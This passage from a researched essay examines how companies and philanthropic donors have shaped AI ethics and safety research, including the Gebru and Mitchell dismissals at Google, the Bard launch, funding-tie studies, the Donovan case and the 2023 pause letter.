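| Recommendation systems such as YouTube's | Concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarization | The final version said such systems can promote accurate information and fairness, and the authors removed all references to Google products |
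| Software for understanding a foreign language | A reference to mistakes made by Google Translate | The authors softened the reference |
| Language models that repeat personal data and copyrighted text | A warning that this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law | The authors removed the legal risks but published the finding |

Shortly before the paper on recommendation systems was published, a senior manager reviewing it asked the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not "hide from the real challenges". The request concerned only this paper, though critics often quote it as if it were Google's general policy. The manager's qualification makes the request milder, but it doesn't seem to have had much effect on the text, since the draft had warned of disinformation and the published version promised accurate information.

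The change to the third paper is easier to defend. Few companies would let their scientists publish opinions about the company's legal liability, because a plaintiff could quote them in court. The researchers also kept their main result, that a model could reproduce a page of a Harry Potter novel, but the process took more than 100 emails. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained internally about what seems to be the same paper. He compared the lawyers' changes to "Big Brother stepping in" and said they had played down the problems and removed references to Google's own technology.

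Google's staff still published a lot of research on AI's harms. Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, said they had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said that teams were testing a questionnaire to assess projects' risks and that most papers would need no extra vetting, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). This is some reassurance, but a company could protect its revenue by controlling only a few papers. One employee who had experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. In 2025 Google DeepMind reportedly tightened its publication rules again.

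### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Margaret Mitchell started Google's Ethical AI team in late 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined her as co-leader in September 2018. While at Microsoft, Gebru had published a study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT showing that face-analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and others nearly always identified the gender of white men correctly but were highly inaccurate for Black women. A Microsoft product manager questioned Gebru about the study, but the company's research lab promoted the press coverage on its homepage.

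Gebru and Mitchell's team of about a dozen people at Google had some success. After a team member spoke to an engineer, Gmail stopped suggesting gendered pronouns in its automatic replies. The team also helped persuade Google to offer face recognition only for public figures and only to vetted media customers, which left potential revenue to Microsoft and Amazon. Gebru and Mitchell complained repeatedly about how Google treated women and Black employees. Gebru admits this made her enemies, and one Google researcher told Simonite that her behavior was "very far outside the norm".

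In September 2020 forty Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, and nobody invited Gebru's team. That month she asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to work with her on the ethical questions these models raised. They and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The title compares a language model to a parrot because the model imitates the patterns in its training text without knowing what the words imply.

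The authors ran no new experiments. They reviewed existing research and described four main risks, which MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* summarized from a draft:

- Training large models uses a lot of electricity and money. Rich organizations get most of the benefit, while climate change hurts poor communities most.
- The training text is too large for anyone to check, so models absorb racist and sexist language. They also reflect the habits of people who write a lot online and miss recent changes in how people speak.
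- Companies can make money from models that manipulate language without understanding it, which draws researchers away from smaller, carefully chosen datasets and from models that might understand.
- Fluent text easily fools people, so propagandists could use it, and even honest mistakes can be serious. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

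Google had a large financial interest in the subject. Its language model BERT helped run its search engine, and search brought in $26.3 billion in a single quarter that year, according to Vice. Gebru had been open with the company about the paper. She had told the communications department about it, and when she told Dean in October, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She submitted the paper for internal review on October 7, and the company approved it the next day.

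In late November Megan Kacholia, an executive two levels above Gebru, called her to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues from it, and gave her until November 27, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then sent a list of the paper's faults to Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, and told him to read it to Gebru but not give her a copy. According to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, the complaints were that the paper treated its subjects "casually", was too bleak, and ignored that Google had engineered its own models to avoid the problems it described.

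In a six-page reply, Gebru asked how she could revise the paper. On Monday, November 30, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. The next day Gebru sent two emails.

In the first email, to Kacholia, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had time to prepare her team. The second email went to a mailing list for women in Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, and their supporters. Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody held the leaders accountable. She described the order to retract the paper as "silencing marginalized voices" and suggested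 looking for ways to put pressure on Google from outside.

On December 2 Kacholia rejected the conditions and wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She said parts of the email to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru tweeted that Google had fired her.

Dean gave the company's account in an email to staff, which Platformer also published. He wrote that the paper didn't meet Google's bar for publication because it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that the authors had shared it one day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He said Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands, which included naming everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and that Google accepted "her decision to resign".

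### What the documents settle

In the emails, Dean and Gebru agree that the company first approved the paper and then reversed its decision, and that Gebru set conditions for staying. Dean says that he and Kacholia made the decision to reverse the approval. Platformer did not publish the email containing Gebru's conditions, so their exact wording is less certain than the rest.

Whether Gebru resigned depends mostly on what the word means. She said she would leave at a later date if Google refused her terms, but Google ended her employment immediately, while she was on vacation. Her manager, Bengio, hadn't heard of any resignation. *What is the Right Response to Employer Misbehavior in Research?*, a blog post by a former colleague from Microsoft's New York lab, calls this a "mischaracterized firing" because only an employee can resign. According to Vice, California law treats a worker as fired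 if she gives notice for a future date and the employer dismisses her immediately. Gebru's offer to leave was also conditional, which makes "resignation" an even less accurate description.

Dean's scientific objection had some merit. The draft cited an estimate that training one model with a search method requiring a great deal of computation would produce 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Google researchers including Dean argued that the true figure for that model was 88 times lower. They had an interest in saying so and published the paper after Gebru had left, but the original estimate does seem to have been badly wrong. Gebru and her co-authors also mentioned some work on efficiency and bias in the draft, though they thought it had not gone far enough.

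A weak section is an ordinary reason to revise a paper, and Gebru had asked how to revise it. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that Google's reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The complaint about the deadline is even weaker, because Google employees who examined internal review data found that most approvals came just before a deadline and that 41% came after it. Gebru's treatment looks like the double standard that Martin considers the best sign of suppression.

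Google also had a reason to act against Gebru that was unrelated to language models. She had emailed hundreds of colleagues telling them to stop working on a company program and seek outside pressure on the company, and many companies would discipline a manager for that. But Google ordered the paper retracted before she sent the email, so the email can't have been the reason for the order. Google probably suppressed the paper, at least in the form its authors wanted, and dismissed Gebru for a mixture of reasons.

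Nobody has established who first objected to the paper or why. Some employees thought that Google was protecting its search business. Others suspected that ethics groups with closer ties to the product teams resented Gebru's group for writing about a subject they considered theirs. Gebru blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship. Google later said that managers had withheld the detailed feedback because they feared she would circulate it inside the company. It is also unclear whether the paper went through the sensitive-topics review.

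The attempt to keep the criticism quiet failed. The paper came out in March 2021 and became far better known than most literature reviews. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* reproduces the published author list, in which Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Several other Google co-authors left their names off. Bender had asked reporters not to identify them, and said that her university tenure protected her.

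### Mitchell's dismissal and what Google changed

Mitchell believed that discrimination had played a part in Gebru's departure. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she wrote a program to search her work email for her notes on incidents that supported this. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its network. It dismissed her on February 19 and said, in a statement quoted by AFP, that she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Her lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity".

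Google had a better case against Mitchell than against Gebru, because it named a specific rule and the account of the email search makes it plausible that she broke the rule. Outsiders can't tell what else she copied, or whether Google would have dismissed another employee for the same thing. She had told Reuters in December that the company risked "a serious problem of censorship", so managers had a motive to be strict with her.

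By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Some academics refused to review Google's papers, and one turned down a $60,000 grant. The conference that had accepted the paper stopped taking Google's sponsorship. Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru's team sent Pichai a list of demands, including her return at a higher level and freedom for researchers to contest the company's "immediate revenue agendas". Bengio lost some of his responsibilities in a reorganization and resigned in April.

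Google didn't reinstate Gebru. Dean apologized for not handling her departure "with more sensitivity", but not for the decision itself. He also said that progress on diversity would count in top executives' performance reviews. Google put its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, a senior Black engineering executive who had shown interest in Gebru's paper before the dispute. Researchers were to get clearer guidance on goals and priorities. A Google source told Simonite this meant that lawyers and product teams would be more involved in sensitive projects, so the reform made the process clearer but didn't make the researchers more independent.

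In March a group of employees asked Congress for stronger whistleblower protection for AI researchers. Unlike the Maven protesters, they sought outside help because they no longer expected management to give way. Gebru drew a similar conclusion and began raising money for an independent research institute.

### Facebook's responsible-AI team

Karen Hao wrote in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021) that Facebook kept its ethics staff away from its most serious problems. Facebook arranged for her to interview Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had helped spread machine learning throughout the company and then led its Responsible AI team. She found that the team worked mainly on bias, meaning whether an algorithm treated different groups of users fairly, and did little about misinformation and polarization. Hao argued that this suited the company, because work on bias might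 help it avoid regulation and didn't threaten growth.

Part of the explanation is harmless, since other Facebook teams handled misinformation and someone had to work on bias. But Hao reported that Facebook's pursuit of growth also limited what those teams could do. Facebook tested how changes to its algorithms affected engagement, and dropped those that reduced it too much. A former researcher told her that his team had proposed changing what users saw if their posts suggested depression, even if they then spent less time on Facebook. He said managers didn't take up the idea. A Facebook spokesperson said she could find no record of the proposal.

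Another former researcher said the policy team had used fairness to block a medical misinformation detector. The detector reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, but it affected conservative users more than liberal ones, and the policy team wanted the difference removed first. The researcher thought this made the detector pointless. This is one anonymous person's account, but it shows how a company could use one ethical aim to obstruct another. In Hao's account, nobody had to edit a paper or fire anyone to get this result. In November 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, broke up the Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI, where it said they would continue to work on safety.

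### Bard and Microsoft's ethics team, 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google and Microsoft hurried to launch chatbots of their own. The New York Times article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (2023) reported that two Google reviewers had recommended against launching Google's chatbot, Bard, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their report and played down the risks, according to people familiar with the process.

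Gennai disputed this. She said the reviewers weren't supposed to recommend for or against a launch, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the report. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported her as also saying that she had passed the assessment to a group of senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental release with extra safeguards. Bloomberg quoted one employee who had tested Bard and called it "a pathological liar", and an internal message in which an employee begged colleagues not to launch it.

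The two accounts are compatible on the main point, that reviewers thought Bard wasn't ready and senior people launched it anyway. They may have honestly disagreed. Google released Bard as an experiment with warnings, and the harm from a chatbot's bad advice depends a lot on whether users believe it. But if Gennai removed a recommendation before the decision-makers saw it, she took away information they needed. Only comparing the original report with the edited one could settle whether she did. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that May to speak freely about AI's dangers, said the company had acted responsibly.

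Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in March 2023 as part of 10,000 layoffs, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton of Platformer reported. The team had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 members at its largest in 2020, and a reorganization in October 2022 reduced it to about seven. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the staff in a recorded meeting about the reorganization that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he probably wouldn't, because the pressure remained.

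This is unusually good evidence of motive, since Montgomery was explaining the decision to the people it affected. Microsoft did keep its Office of Responsible AI, which set the company's rules, and said it had increased the number of people doing ethics work across its product teams. Former members replied that their team had been the one that turned general rules into product designs. They had warned, for example, that an image generator could copy living artists' styles and cost those artists income. They said Microsoft began testing the tool without adopting their suggestions, while Microsoft said it had made changes to address the concerns.

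### Interviews with staff at other companies

Researchers who interviewed staff at a wider range of companies found much the same problems, though fewer dramatic dismissals. This suggests that the problems were not limited to these cases, which reporters may have covered because they involved conflict.

*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), by Bogdana Rakova and colleagues, draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on responsible AI. Most described companies that acted only after outside pressure, such as bad publicity or the threat of regulation. Their employers often judged them by measures unrelated to preventing harm, and it was unclear who was accountable when something went wrong. Some organizations did better, particularly where senior managers supported the work and staff could raise problems early.

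In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues found that companies' ethics policies often had little connection with what their product teams did. Ethics staff had trouble getting attention because their colleagues were focused on the next launch, and it was hard to show results in companies that judged work by metrics. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Because ethics staff seldom had formal authority, they had to persuade colleagues one at a time and personally bore the risk of annoying them. Employees from marginalized groups found this especially risky. One of Ali's co-authors worked at Google, which makes it harder to dismiss the study as an attack by outsiders.

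David Widder and colleagues looked beyond ethics teams in *It's about power* (2023), surveying 115 software practitioners and interviewing 21, some of them at nonprofits and companies outside the technology industry. Their concerns ranged from small bugs to military uses, and some doubted that their industry should exist. Many had noticed a problem but lacked the power to fix it, and people who depended on their employer for income or a visa had more reason to keep quiet. Companies that respond to scandals with ethics training don't solve this problem, because training helps people recognize harm but doesn't give them any say over a launch.

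None of these studies can show how common such experiences are, because the samples are small and people with a grievance may be more willing to talk. The interviewees mostly described colleagues who ignored them or had other priorities, which is closer to Mitchell's early years at Google than to her dismissal. She told Simonite that in those years "it was like people really appreciated what I was saying, and then nothing happened."

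## Company and philanthropic money in university AI research

Tenure protected Emily Bender when she put her name on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, but it doesn't pay for doctoral students, data or computing power. AI researchers often turn to technology companies for these, while research on existential risk has relied heavily on a few wealthy donors with strong views.

### What companies provide

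Companies give grants to individual professors and fellowships to their students, and they also affect who gets public money. Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, points out that public funding agencies increasingly expect applicants to have an industrial partner. Britain's engineering research council listed Microsoft as a partner on more than £340 million of funding. Companies also take doctoral students as interns, hire many of them afterwards, and supply staff for the committees that choose conference papers. Kirkham argues, plausibly but without measurements, that academics will hesitate to criticize a company that can help or hurt their careers in so many ways.

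Companies also have most of the people and machines. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured this in a 2023 *Science* article, which their institute, MIT IDE, announced in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out of deep learning.

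A professor who can't afford to train a large model has to study one that a company built, under terms the company sets. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety testing. Most terms of service forbid deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and the signers worried that a company could suspend the account of anyone who did.

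In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had collected through their browsers. Facebook said it had to protect its users' privacy and comply with an order from the Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the commission replied that the order allowed good-faith research in the public interest. This case is better evidence of interference than the total amount any company gave in grants, because Facebook acted against a particular project and its legal excuse was weak. Its concern about privacy may still have been partly sincere.

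### How many researchers have company ties

Estimates of how much research has company ties range from 10% to 97%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla counted people, listing the research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, then searching websites and CVs for grants, student funding and jobs from large technology companies. Mohamed Abdalla had himself interned at Google.

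Other researchers counted papers with links to companies. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for companies among the funders that authors acknowledged. Hagendorff and Meding searched the acknowledgments of papers by university authors for any company's name, which would also include papers that thanked a company for equipment or advice. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, took 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP, a leading conference on language research, and checked who employed their authors.

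The newest figures are for social media research, not AI. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the previous three to five years, the period the journals' own rules cover.

| Study | Sample | What counted as a tie | Share with a tie |
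|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers at ten AI conferences, 2018–2022 | Acknowledged company funding | 10% |
| Hagendorff and Meding | University-only papers at three conferences, 2015–2019 | A company's name in the acknowledgments | 15–20% |
| Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson | Papers at leading AI conferences, 2020 | At least one company author | 38% |
| Aitken and colleagues | 100 EMNLP papers, 2022 | At least one company author | 44% |
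| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 social media articles | Recent funding, employment or joint work | 49% |
| *The Grey Hoodie Project* | 149 professors with known funding | A company grant or award at any time | 52% |
| *The Grey Hoodie Project* | 33 professors with known funding who had published on AI ethics | Any company grant, student funding or job, ever | 97% |

The 97% figure is the most striking but probably the least informative, because it counts an internship from decades ago the same as a current grant and leaves out 16 ethics professors whose histories the Abdallas couldn't establish. If none of those 16 had any ties, the share would be 65%.

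The Abdallas' data also suggest that companies weren't singling out ethicists. Among professors working on AI whose funding was known, 48 of 83 (58%) had received a company grant or award. The share was the same among those who had published on AI ethics, at 19 of 33. The simplest explanation is that companies fund computer science professors for their expertise in AI, whether or not they also write about ethics.

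Public and nonprofit bodies fund more academic AI research than companies do. Gnewuch and Ruas found that public or nonprofit bodies had funded 51% of the conference papers they studied, about five times as many as companies had. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022, the last year they covered.

But acknowledgments and public records miss a lot. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Of the 227 social media articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie covered by the journals' disclosure rules. The true share in AI could therefore be well above 10%, although these figures come from another field.

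Only 21% of social media researchers in the sample had company ties, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of all company support, measured in years. But researchers with ties were influential. Almost all authors with six or more articles in the sample had company ties, as did about a third of the academic editors. None of the published articles disclosed an editor's tie.

NeurIPS has required authors to disclose financial conflicts of interest since 2020. Hagendorff and Meding support such rules but warn that they can backfire. They cite research finding that disclosure sometimes made people trust a biased expert more, and that experts who had disclosed an interest felt freer to exaggerate.

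### A conference on AI ethics

FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in AI, takes sponsorship from the companies whose products its members study. Microsoft (2022) announced that it was sponsoring that year's conference and listed 17 papers and nine steering committee members among its contributions.

Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, base much of their criticism on one paper, an audit of hiring software sold by Pymetrics. The software scored job applicants by how much they resembled an employer's successful staff. Pymetrics paid a team at Northeastern University to check whether the software met a US guideline on discrimination, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The software passed. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for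 Pymetrics, including its chief executive, and the lead academic sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited".

The audit team disclosed the funding and the limits on their work, and wrote that the company had not altered the audit's methods or results. They could not have seen the company's code without its cooperation. Young and colleagues object that the company chose the audit's question, and that the team would probably not have submitted a paper that contradicted the company's claims. They don't show that any result was wrong. The first objection is strong, because software can meet the four-fifths guideline and still be a poor way to choose staff. The second is speculation, though "independently audited" was a misleading description.

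FAccT also published "Stochastic Parrots" in 2021 and Young and colleagues' critique of FAccT itself in 2022. If companies controlled the conference, it would have had good reason to reject both papers. Young and colleagues argue that critics who take part make the conference look more independent than it is. That may be true, but if publishing critics and rejecting them both count as evidence of company control, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

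### Which questions get asked

Companies could influence the choice of topics more than the results. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used OpenAI's models to sort the papers and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. They found that companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while research on bias came mostly from universities.

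They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words connected with risks in everyday use, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "persuasive". These words appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. After adjusting for shared authorship, universities had produced 53 papers on misinformation and companies had produced eight.

Strauss and colleagues attribute this neglect partly to commercial interests, which fits Google's legal edits to its researchers' papers. But universities neglected most of these topics too. Companies published six papers on flattery, persuasion and similar behavior, and universities published 16, about 0.4% of each group's output. Companies published 24 papers on false statements and coding errors, and universities published 28, although universities published more than twice as many papers overall. University researchers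 may be avoiding these subjects because only the companies have data on how millions of people use their chatbots.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a clearer pattern in social media research. Company ties were unusually common in papers on why people share false news, and rare in papers on how a platform's structure spreads it. This would suit a company that preferred to blame its users. But ties were about as common as expected in research on mental health, a topic just as awkward for the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also say they cannot prove that money caused the difference.

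Companies also influence research topics by making the tools researchers use. In Aitken and colleagues' sample, 87 of the 100 papers used a pre-trained model, and companies make nearly all such models. Companies contributed to only 13.3% of the papers added to the field's main archive in 2022, but they had produced more than three times that share of the recent models, datasets and earlier results on which the sample most depended. Aitken and colleagues say this doesn't prove capture. A researcher can use Google's model to show its flaws.

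### The tobacco comparison

The Abdallas compare technology companies with cigarette makers. In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, the cigarette companies bought full-page advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people who protected public health. They also set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986, the body boasted that it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

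Lawyers decided which projects the tobacco companies would fund more often than scientists did. They refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking, and they paid for research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The companies also funded a good deal of basic cancer research. Much of it was sound, and it let the companies tell juries how many universities they supported.

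Like the cigarette makers, technology companies have responded to scandals by funding research on the ethics of their products, and they cite the number of papers as evidence of responsibility. But lawsuits forced the cigarette makers to release documents that show historians what they intended. The Abdallas have no such documents from technology companies and don't claim that these companies set out to influence universities. They also accept that people generally think technology has done more good than harm, and that its harms are harder to trace than deaths from smoking.

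The Abdallas admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction". Academics who read early drafts had been defensive and insisted that peer review would protect them. The Abdallas reasonably answered that medical journal editors use peer review and still worry about conflicts of interest. But the comparison encourages readers to assume bad intentions that the evidence doesn't show. AI companies need AI researchers to build their products, which gives most of their grants an ordinary explanation. Cigarette makers had no such need for cancer researchers, so their grants were suspicious from the start.

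Drug research is a better comparison because medical researchers have measured how funding affects findings. Young and colleagues cite reviews of clinical trials showing that company-sponsored trials favor the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. This can happen even when the methods are rigorous, because a company can publish selectively or interpret the data generously.

The AI studies count grants, authors, topics and citations, but they don't compare funded and unfunded papers on the same question to see whether the answers differ. Hagendorff and Meding assume that the influence is mostly on research agendas.

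Suppose a company pays fifty professors to make face recognition equally accurate for everyone, and nobody pays to find out whether the police should use it at all. All fifty papers could be honest and correct, and the research as a whole would still favor the company. Disclosing the funding would do little about this, because disclosure helps readers judge the papers that exist, and the problem is the research that nobody did. Public money for research on whether the police should use face recognition would help more.

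Showing that money makes researchers keep quiet is even harder. The 19 ethics professors with company grants were in the Abdallas' sample because they had published on AI ethics, so the money hadn't silenced them altogether. It may have led them to treat fairness as a mathematical problem, as the Abdallas suspect, but computer scientists tend to do that anyway. A proper test, which none of these studies attempted, might compare what professors published after narrowly winning a company grant with what others published after narrowly missing one.

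### Joan Donovan and Harvard

Joan Donovan's accusation against Harvard is the best-known claim that a donor's interests ended a researcher's work. Donovan ran a research project on online misinformation at the Harvard Kennedy School. In October 2021 she obtained internal Facebook documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee, and planned to put them in a public archive. That month, at a meeting of the school's supporters, Facebook's former head of communications, Elliot Schrage, challenged her about the documents. In December the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook's founder and his wife, announced a $500 million gift to Harvard for an institute on natural and artificial intelligence.

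In 2022 the school's dean, Douglas Elmendorf, told her that the project would have to end by mid-2024. Her job ended in August 2023. In December 2023, with the help of the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, she sent a complaint to Harvard, the US Department of Education and the Massachusetts attorney general. She alleged that the school had restricted her hiring and fundraising and then pushed her out to protect its relationship with Facebook's founder and executives.

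Harvard called the allegations of unfair treatment and donor interference false. It said that its rules required a faculty member to lead any research project, that Donovan was staff, and that it had tried and failed to find a professor to take over the project. It also said that it hadn't fired her and had offered her part-time teaching. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative denied any involvement. In 2024 the Chronicle of Higher Education published an investigation in which former colleagues disputed parts of her account.

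The timing supports Donovan's account, and Harvard had an obvious motive. But universities usually negotiate gifts of this size for a long time, so the gift was probably not a reward for acting against her. No public document shows that Facebook or the philanthropy asked Harvard to remove her, although a dean worried about donors might have acted without being asked. Harvard also went ahead with an archive of the Facebook documents under another researcher, which would be odd if it was trying to suppress them. The best test is whether Harvard enforced its faculty rule equally against other staff-led projects. Without that comparison, the public evidence fits Donovan's account and Harvard's about equally well.

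### Safety philanthropy

Donors who worry about existential risk have also shaped university research. The largest is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley, and in 2021 it added about $11 million. It gave $2.4 million in 2017 for safety research in Montreal, where Yoshua Bengio worked, and $55 million in 2019 to start a center on technology and security policy at Georgetown University. From 2018 it also funded fellowships for doctoral students in AI. In 2022 it gave about $13 million for research at MIT led by Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the 2023 *Science* article on industry's influence.

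These sums are small compared with what companies spend on AI, but they were very large for a field with few other funders. The donors also had ties to AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. Both Amodeis later helped found Anthropic. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing these relationships, but the conflict of interest remained.

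Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined this community's habits in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They looked at online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions, and they argue that these activities reinforce one another and closely tie members' moral convictions to their factual claims. A student might read about extinction risk on a forum, take career advice from a group that considers it the world's most pressing problem, and then win a fellowship from a donor who agrees. Each step is innocent, but the student may meet few people who doubt that extinction risk is so pressing.

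This resembles "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers who already suit it. But companies tend to reward reassurance, whereas safety philanthropists may reward alarm. Strauss and colleagues blame "x-risk" ideology as well as commerce for the neglect of everyday harms, and they name Russell's center as one route by which that ideology entered universities. Their own funders include the Omidyar Network and the Sloan Foundation.

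The claim that philanthropic money changes beliefs is no better proven than the claim about company money. Ahmed and her colleagues studied a community's practices but didn't compare its members' views before and after they received grants. Two facts count against a simple version of the claim. Bengio's institute took the Montreal grant in 2017, but he became a prominent advocate for action on extinction risk only in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Also in 2023, Open Philanthropy held an essay contest with $225,000 in prizes and gave the two top prizes to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon and to one attacking a well-known argument for expecting catastrophe. Still, a funder can reward a few critics while giving most of its grants to people who agree with it.

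Donors' money does not guarantee that a research institute can stay at a university. In 2018, Open Philanthropy approved up to about £13 million for Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, but the university closed the institute in April 2024. The institute complained of "administrative headwinds" and said that Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen its hiring and fundraising since 2020. Nobody has produced evidence that Oxford objected to the institute's views on AI.

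The funders' main defense is that nobody else would pay for the research. Open Philanthropy chooses causes partly by how neglected they are, and Karnofsky argued in 2016, correctly at the time, that very few donors were working on the risks of advanced AI. David Krueger's experience in Montreal suggests that a student who wanted to study the subject in 2013 would have struggled to find even a sympathetic supervisor.

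The defense is weaker now because a university researcher with a safety concern has more places to apply for money than in 2016. The US National Science Foundation started a program on the safety of learning systems in 2023, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside alignment research that December. In 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute launched an alignment fund worth £15 million. But these sources aren't fully separate from the old ones. Open Philanthropy paid for part of the American program, and Anthropic and Amazon supported the British fund. Researchers may still find it hard to avoid both the companies and the donors who have invested in them.

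## Extinction warnings become public, and the charge that they serve the companies

Until 2023, most senior AI researchers who thought their work might lead to human extinction kept quiet about it or wrote about it in cautious technical language. Within about ten weeks in spring 2023, two of the field's most famous scientists and the heads of three frontier labs publicly endorsed warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Many of their colleagues were suspicious, partly because the labs were selling the technology they were warning about.

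### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, asked all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. If the labs would not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to agree on safety rules that outsiders would audit. OpenAI had recently written that labs might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and the signers replied that this point had come.

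More than 31,000 people eventually signed. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among the first signers, along with Connor Leahy, who had once decided not to release his copy of GPT-2 and now ran an AI company. Some of the early signatures were fake, including Yann LeCun's. Few people at the leading labs signed, and none of those labs paused.

Musk had an obvious interest in slowing OpenAI down. He had left it on bad terms, and he announced a rival company, xAI, that July. His foundation had also given the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, which made it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. But most of the signers had no AI company of their own, so his motives are weak evidence of theirs.

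### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, resigned from Google in spring 2023, aged 75, after working there part-time for a decade. He told The New York Times that he regretted his life's work because of how people might misuse it. Fortune (2023) reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

Some readers took Hinton's resignation as an attack on Google. He tweeted that he had left so he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly", according to WHDH. Truth or Fiction reports that he later said he might have overreacted to the newspaper's article and had only been "correcting a nuance".

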